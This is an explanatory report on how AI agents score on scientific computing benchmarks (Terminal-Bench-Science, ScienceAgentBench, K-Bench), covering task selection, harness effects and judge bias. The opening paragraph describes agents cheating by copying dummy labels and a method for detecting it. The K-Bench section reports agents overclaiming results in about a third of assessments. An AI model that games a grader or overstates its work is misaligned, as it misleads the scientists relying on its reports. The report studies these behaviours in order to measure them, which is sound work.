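A more direct method is to plant a shortcut that leaves a recognisable mark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for command-line tasks, so a script can count the agents that use the shortcut. ScienceAgentBench could do the same by replacing each −1 in its dummy labels with a believable but false label. An agent that copied the column would then submit a pattern of errors that an agent that did the analysis would be unlikely to produce. The grader could report cheating separately from ordinary failure,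 though only for that one shortcut.

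## How good are current agents, and do their scores carry over to real research?

Terminal-Bench-Science is the broadest recent test of agents on scientific computing. A team led by Stanford researchers released version 0.1 in August 2026, when the best agent had a success rate of 30.0%. By late October the best rate was 68.1%. Agents clearly improved in those two months, but probably by less than the scores suggest, because of how the developers chose the tasks.

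### Seventy tasks from 920 proposals

The tasks come from scientists' own work. The call for contributions from Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark, ruled out toy problems and textbook exercises. Terminal-Bench later announced that it had received 920 proposals, of which reviewers approved 464. Contributors then built and submitted 386 tasks, and version 0.1 includes 70 of them.

According to its website, Terminal-Bench-Science has 19 tasks in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, 9 in engineering and 8 in the Earth sciences. In one task, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, following experts' written rules. In another, it identifies the cells in images of melanomas and compares how far immune cells got into the tumours of patients who did and didn't respond to treatment. But three tasks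 are formal mathematical proofs and five are optimisation problems, so the overall score only partly measures data analysis.

*Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, describes how tasks are reviewed. A language model screens each proposal, and two levels of human reviewers check it for unclear instructions and mismatches with the grader. Once the task is finished, an oracle agent submits the reference solution, a cheating agent tries to pass without doing the work, and leading models attempt the task, which gives an idea of how hard it is. The grader runs in a separate environment from the agent.

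These defences are strong by the standards of this field, but the Veritas team's tests of the graders showed that they are not perfect. Scoring is also stricter than in ScienceAgentBench, which counts the best of three attempts. Here, each agent attempts every task three times, and its score is the share of all 210 runs that pass.

### From 30% to 68%

The table shows part of the leaderboard as Snorkel AI reproduced it in late October.

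| Model | Harness | Released (2026) | Success rate | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | September | 68.1% | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | September | 63.3% | $4,874 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | September | 40.0% | $6,250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | July | 30.0% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | July | 22.4% | $4,220 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | June | 21.4% | $14,180 |
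| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | September | 15.7% | $386 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | September | 14.3% | $3,071 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | September | 12.4% | $1,120 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | July | 3.3% | $383 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 143 runs at three attempts per task, so it must have passed at least 48 of the 70 tasks at least once. This answers one worry about the low scores in August, which was that many of the tasks might be impossible.

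The cost per pass, calculated by dividing the cost by the number of passes, also fell. It is about $111 for Opus 5 and $35 for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs only about $12 per pass, but about five in six of its results are wrong, so someone has to check which ones are correct.

Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is only ten runs out of 210. The leaderboard gives Astra's score a standard error of 3.2 points, which is right if all 210 runs are independent. But the runs are three attempts at each of 70 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 70 independent results, and the standard error would be 5.6 points. The two models also ran in different harnesses, and SciWorkBench's comparison of the same models under two harnesses showed how much the harness can affect scores.

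Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, gives another reason to ignore small gaps in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. Hu blames pass/fail grading, which discards most of the information from a run. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with tied pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantities that the tests reduced to pass or fail. In a data analysis, such a quantity might be the size of the error in an estimate.

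Astra did best in mathematics (80.4%) and the Earth sciences (79.2%), followed by engineering (70.4%), the life sciences (59.6%) and the physical sciences (58.8%). Without the mathematical tasks, its overall rate would be 64.2%. The order of the fields is fairly uncertain, because the Earth sciences have only 24 runs. But the life and physical sciences have over 50 each, and Astra failed about two in five of those runs.

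Companies' own figures don't always match the leaderboard. OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra, close to the leaderboard's later 68.1%. But Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1, in a table that Vellum reproduces, while the leaderboard shows 40.0%. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 13 points.

Refusals could be part of the reason. Fable's safeguards make it decline some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and testers must decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let another model take over. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that this choice changed the model's score on an older version of Terminal-Bench from 85.0% to 79.0%. The effect was much larger in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, where the earlier Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when testers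 counted refusals as failures.

However, some other difference between the two set-ups probably matters more than refusals in biology in explaining the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science. Refusals in biology should have hurt Fable 5.1 most in the life sciences, but it scored 38.6% there, almost the same as its overall 40.0%. Its gap to Opus 5.5 was also smaller in the life sciences than in the physical sciences, Earth sciences or mathematics.

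Both companies have released newer models since October. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which Artificial Analysis published after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, puts OpenAI first on version 0.1 in the company's own tests. The developers were already preparing version 0.2, with a deadline of 5 October for new tasks.

### Tasks that the best models of August couldn't do

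The developers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for the leading models of the time, which they name as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to stay useful as models improve, but it lowers those two models' scores relative to those of any later model.

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate tasks. Both solve the same 400, and each solves 100 that the other can't. The developers test A and remove every task it solves. Of the 500 tasks left, A solves none and B solves 100, so B appears to be 20 percentage points better. If B came out a month after A, the leaderboard would falsely suggest rapid progress.

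The real selection was milder, since Opus 5 still passed 30% of its runs. A rough comparison also suggests that it didn't hurt the two named models in particular. Opus 5 scored 12.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a more general set of command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2 points lower. Claude Fable 5, which the developers don't name as a yardstick, also scored 12.7 points lower. The selection more likely favoured tasks that were hard for that whole generation of models, which would still make the next generation look better than it is.

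Results on other benchmarks are consistent with this. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 46 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of general command-line work, it added 21, according to The Next Web (2026). It added only about five points on GeneBench-Pro and one on BixBench3, which both cover biology. Their subject matter can't explain the smaller gains, because Astra gained 42 points on Terminal-Bench-Science's life science tasks. Selection is one plausible reason for the difference, and another is that newer models may have had more training in command-line work.

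Companies may also have trained the new models on some of the tasks, possibly by accident, because contributors built the tasks in a public repository.

Still, selection can't account for all of the gains. Between August and September, the success rate of Google's small Gemini Flash model rose from 5.7% to 12.4%, and Grok's rose from 7.1% to 14.3%. The developers weren't trying to defeat the predecessors of these models, which also failed most of the tasks that stronger models could do. Fable 5.1 also nearly doubled Fable 5's score. The safest reading is that agents made large gains on this kind of work in the autumn of 2026, but that 46 points overstates Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in scientific computing in general.

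A low score on a newly selected benchmark is just as easy to misread. On 31 August, Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, cited the 30% score alongside the view that general scientific competence "remains far off". Within a week, Anthropic reported 52.6% and OpenAI 64.6%. The view may still be right, but the low score was not good evidence for it, because the tasks were chosen to be too hard for current models.

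### A leaderboard that stopped in 2025

Scores on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, by contrast make it look as if agents have stopped improving at data analysis or even got worse. The top score on its public leaderboard at Princeton, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard project, was 33.3% in April 2026, lower than the 42.2% that o1-preview achieved in 2024.

Neither conclusion follows. Each leaderboard entry is a single run, whereas o1-preview's 42.2% was a best-of-three score, and its average was only 27.1%. More importantly, the newest models on the leaderboard were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. To show a plateau, newer models would have to be tested and score no higher. The newer models that Moussa and colleagues ran on the original tasks did score higher, up to 44.1%, and even those models are now old.

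The leaderboard is more useful as evidence of how harnesses affect scores. OpenAI's o3 ranks first with the simple self-debugging loop, solving 34 of the 102 tasks (33.3%), and third from last with a general-purpose harness, solving 10 (9.8%). The second result alone would put o3 below Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 12.7% at a total cost of 19 cents.

Seven models appear on the leaderboard twice. Each model's two scores differ by 6 to 24 points, and the lower-scoring run always cost more. Each score comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences, but not o3's. Anyone who quotes a ScienceAgentBench score to show what a model can or can't do should therefore also give the harness and the model's date.

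### What happens with scientists' own requests

The tasks in these benchmarks have been through months of editing, but a scientist usually spends only a few minutes writing a request to an AI system. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on such quickly written requests. They work at K-Dense, the company whose agent scored 90% on BixBench-Verified-50, and the requests came from users of its commercial platform.

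Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and took the first message from each, word for word, with any attached files. Some models refused some requests, so they kept only the 178 that all nine models ran to completion. Of these, 59 are in the life sciences, 59 in medicine and health, 43 in the physical sciences, engineering and computing, and 17 in chemistry and materials. Seven in ten came with at least one file.

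Every model ran once on each request in August 2026, in the same basic harness with web access. The platform's own databases and scientific instructions were switched off, so the results measure the models, not K-Dense's product.

Nobody knows the right answers to these requests, so three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Grok 4.5, graded the work. The judges saw the request, the final answer and a log of the run, with the agent's name removed, and could open the files the agent produced. Each judge scored eight qualities from 0 to 10, including scientific accuracy, data handling, communication and honesty, and then gave an overall score. An 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

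| Model | Scientific accuracy | Communication | Quality of output files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 8.80 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 8.51 | 6.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 8.38 | 7.62 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 8.35 | 6.95 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.85 | 8.31 | 6.78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 7.76 | 5.70 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5.22 | 5.43 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 6.54 | 2.09 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.62 | 3.85 | 1.38 |

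Every model scored higher for communication than for accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that every model is better at presenting its work than at doing it. The scores can't quite show that, because the two aren't in the same units and the judges may be more generous about prose. Comparing the gap across models is more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash's communication score is 2.3 points above its accuracy score, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is only 0.7 above. A scientist who judged these two models by how well their reports read would overestimate Gemini by more.

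#### Rankings are steadier than scores

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall average, 8.04, and Opus 5 was second with 7.62, but the order depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three judges, and it scored Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two did, both of which ranked Opus 5 first. The two models are best treated as tied, as they were in SciWorkBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge.

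Further down, the judges ranked the models in almost the same order but differed widely on how good the work was. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 22.2% of runs as good enough to satisfy the scientist with no follow-up, while Qwen3.8-Max rated 48.9% that highly. This happens when one judge scores every run a couple of points lower, which preserves the ranking but greatly changes the number of acceptable analyses. K-Bench is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol handles such requests better than Gemma, but poor evidence of how often a scientist could use its work.

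Some of the differences don't depend on the judges' taste. Agents left no output file in 47.9% of runs. The judges considered a written answer sufficient in about a third of cases, but they marked files as missing in 22.6% of assessments. Another 224 runs ended because the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can work with at once), and none of these satisfied a majority of the judges.

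The most common fault was overclaiming, or stating a result more strongly than the work supports. The judges marked it in 31.4% of assessments, but they often disagreed about which runs contained it. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of runs, and all three did in 12.9%. It was more common when the request came with files (33.9%) than when it didn't (25.4%), which is a concern for data analysis. Rates varied widely between models, with two below 10% and two above 44%.

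K-Bench didn't include this autumn's models, which may overclaim less. But the newest models still guess too often when recalling facts. In Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer. An agent with data in front of it can check more of what it writes than a model recalling facts.

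#### How far to trust K-Bench

The lack of reference answers is a serious limitation because judges can see that a file is empty but may miss a silent error, just as the agent did. If the hospital's request were in the set, an agent that adjusted for the nurse's late severity scores might get high marks for a careful analysis. The accuracy scores are therefore probably too high for requests that involve difficult statistics. Brueckner and colleagues also did not have human experts do the same work, so nobody has measured how a scientist would score.

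In other ways, the test is harder on agents than normal use, because each agent got only the first message. In a real session, the scientist would answer questions, point out mistakes and ask for a missing file. PersonaScienceBench suggests the best agents would have asked for many of the details the requests left out.

K-Dense also has a commercial interest in finding that unaided models often fall short, because it sells a system built around such models. The team did report results that could count against its own ranking, including its leading model's bias as a judge. But the requests are private, so outsiders can't check how the judges treated them. The requests also came from users of one commercial platform, whose needs may differ from those of scientists in general.

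### Do the rankings carry over?

Four models appear in both K-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science. In Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 passed nine times as many runs as GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that came last with 3.3%. In K-Bench, Luna scored slightly higher than Opus 5 for scientific accuracy. Having a judge from Luna's own model family may explain that lead, but it couldn't have offset a ninefold difference in ability.

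This is probably because the two benchmarks contain very different work. Terminal-Bench-Science keeps only tasks that strong models usually fail, so a weaker model passes almost none of them. Scientists' everyday requests are often easier. On K-Bench, 75% of Opus 5's runs satisfied a majority of judges, compared with a 30% success rate on Terminal-Bench-Science. Luna might answer a routine request nearly as well for much less money, but the stronger model would help a lot with an unusual problem.

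Stronger models have a larger advantage on harder requests. In K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.8 points lower on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest, while Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.4 points lower. When requests came with attached files, the weaker models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower and the strongest scored about the same.

Agents have also produced new research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check a formal proof, so people can rely on it without trusting the agent. No such check exists for the claim that a drug helps, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of skill in data analysis than it might seem. A high score on a research benchmark isn't enough evidence that an agent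 can do new research either. *Chinese AI agent outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research* (Bela, 2026) reports that Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine led the ResearchClawBench leaderboard in July but couldn't yet make new discoveries reliably.

### What a success rate is worth to a scientist

For a scientist, an agent's value depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose an analysis takes T hours by hand and the agent gets it right with probability p. The scientist spends c hours checking the result, and does the analysis by hand if it's wrong. The average saving is then:

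hours saved = pT − c

If an analysis takes a scientist 20 hours to do and five hours to check, an agent with Astra's 68% success rate would save 8.6 hours on average. One with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 16% would waste 1.8 hours on average, even if it were free. Overclaiming reduces the time saved, because scientists who can't rely on an agent's description of its work have to check more of that work.

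The formula assumes that the check catches every mistake. If the scientist misses a quarter of the wrong results, about 11% of the analyses they accept from the first agent will be wrong, and 57% of those from the second. The scientist would also make mistakes doing the analyses by hand, so an 11% error rate could be better or worse than their own.
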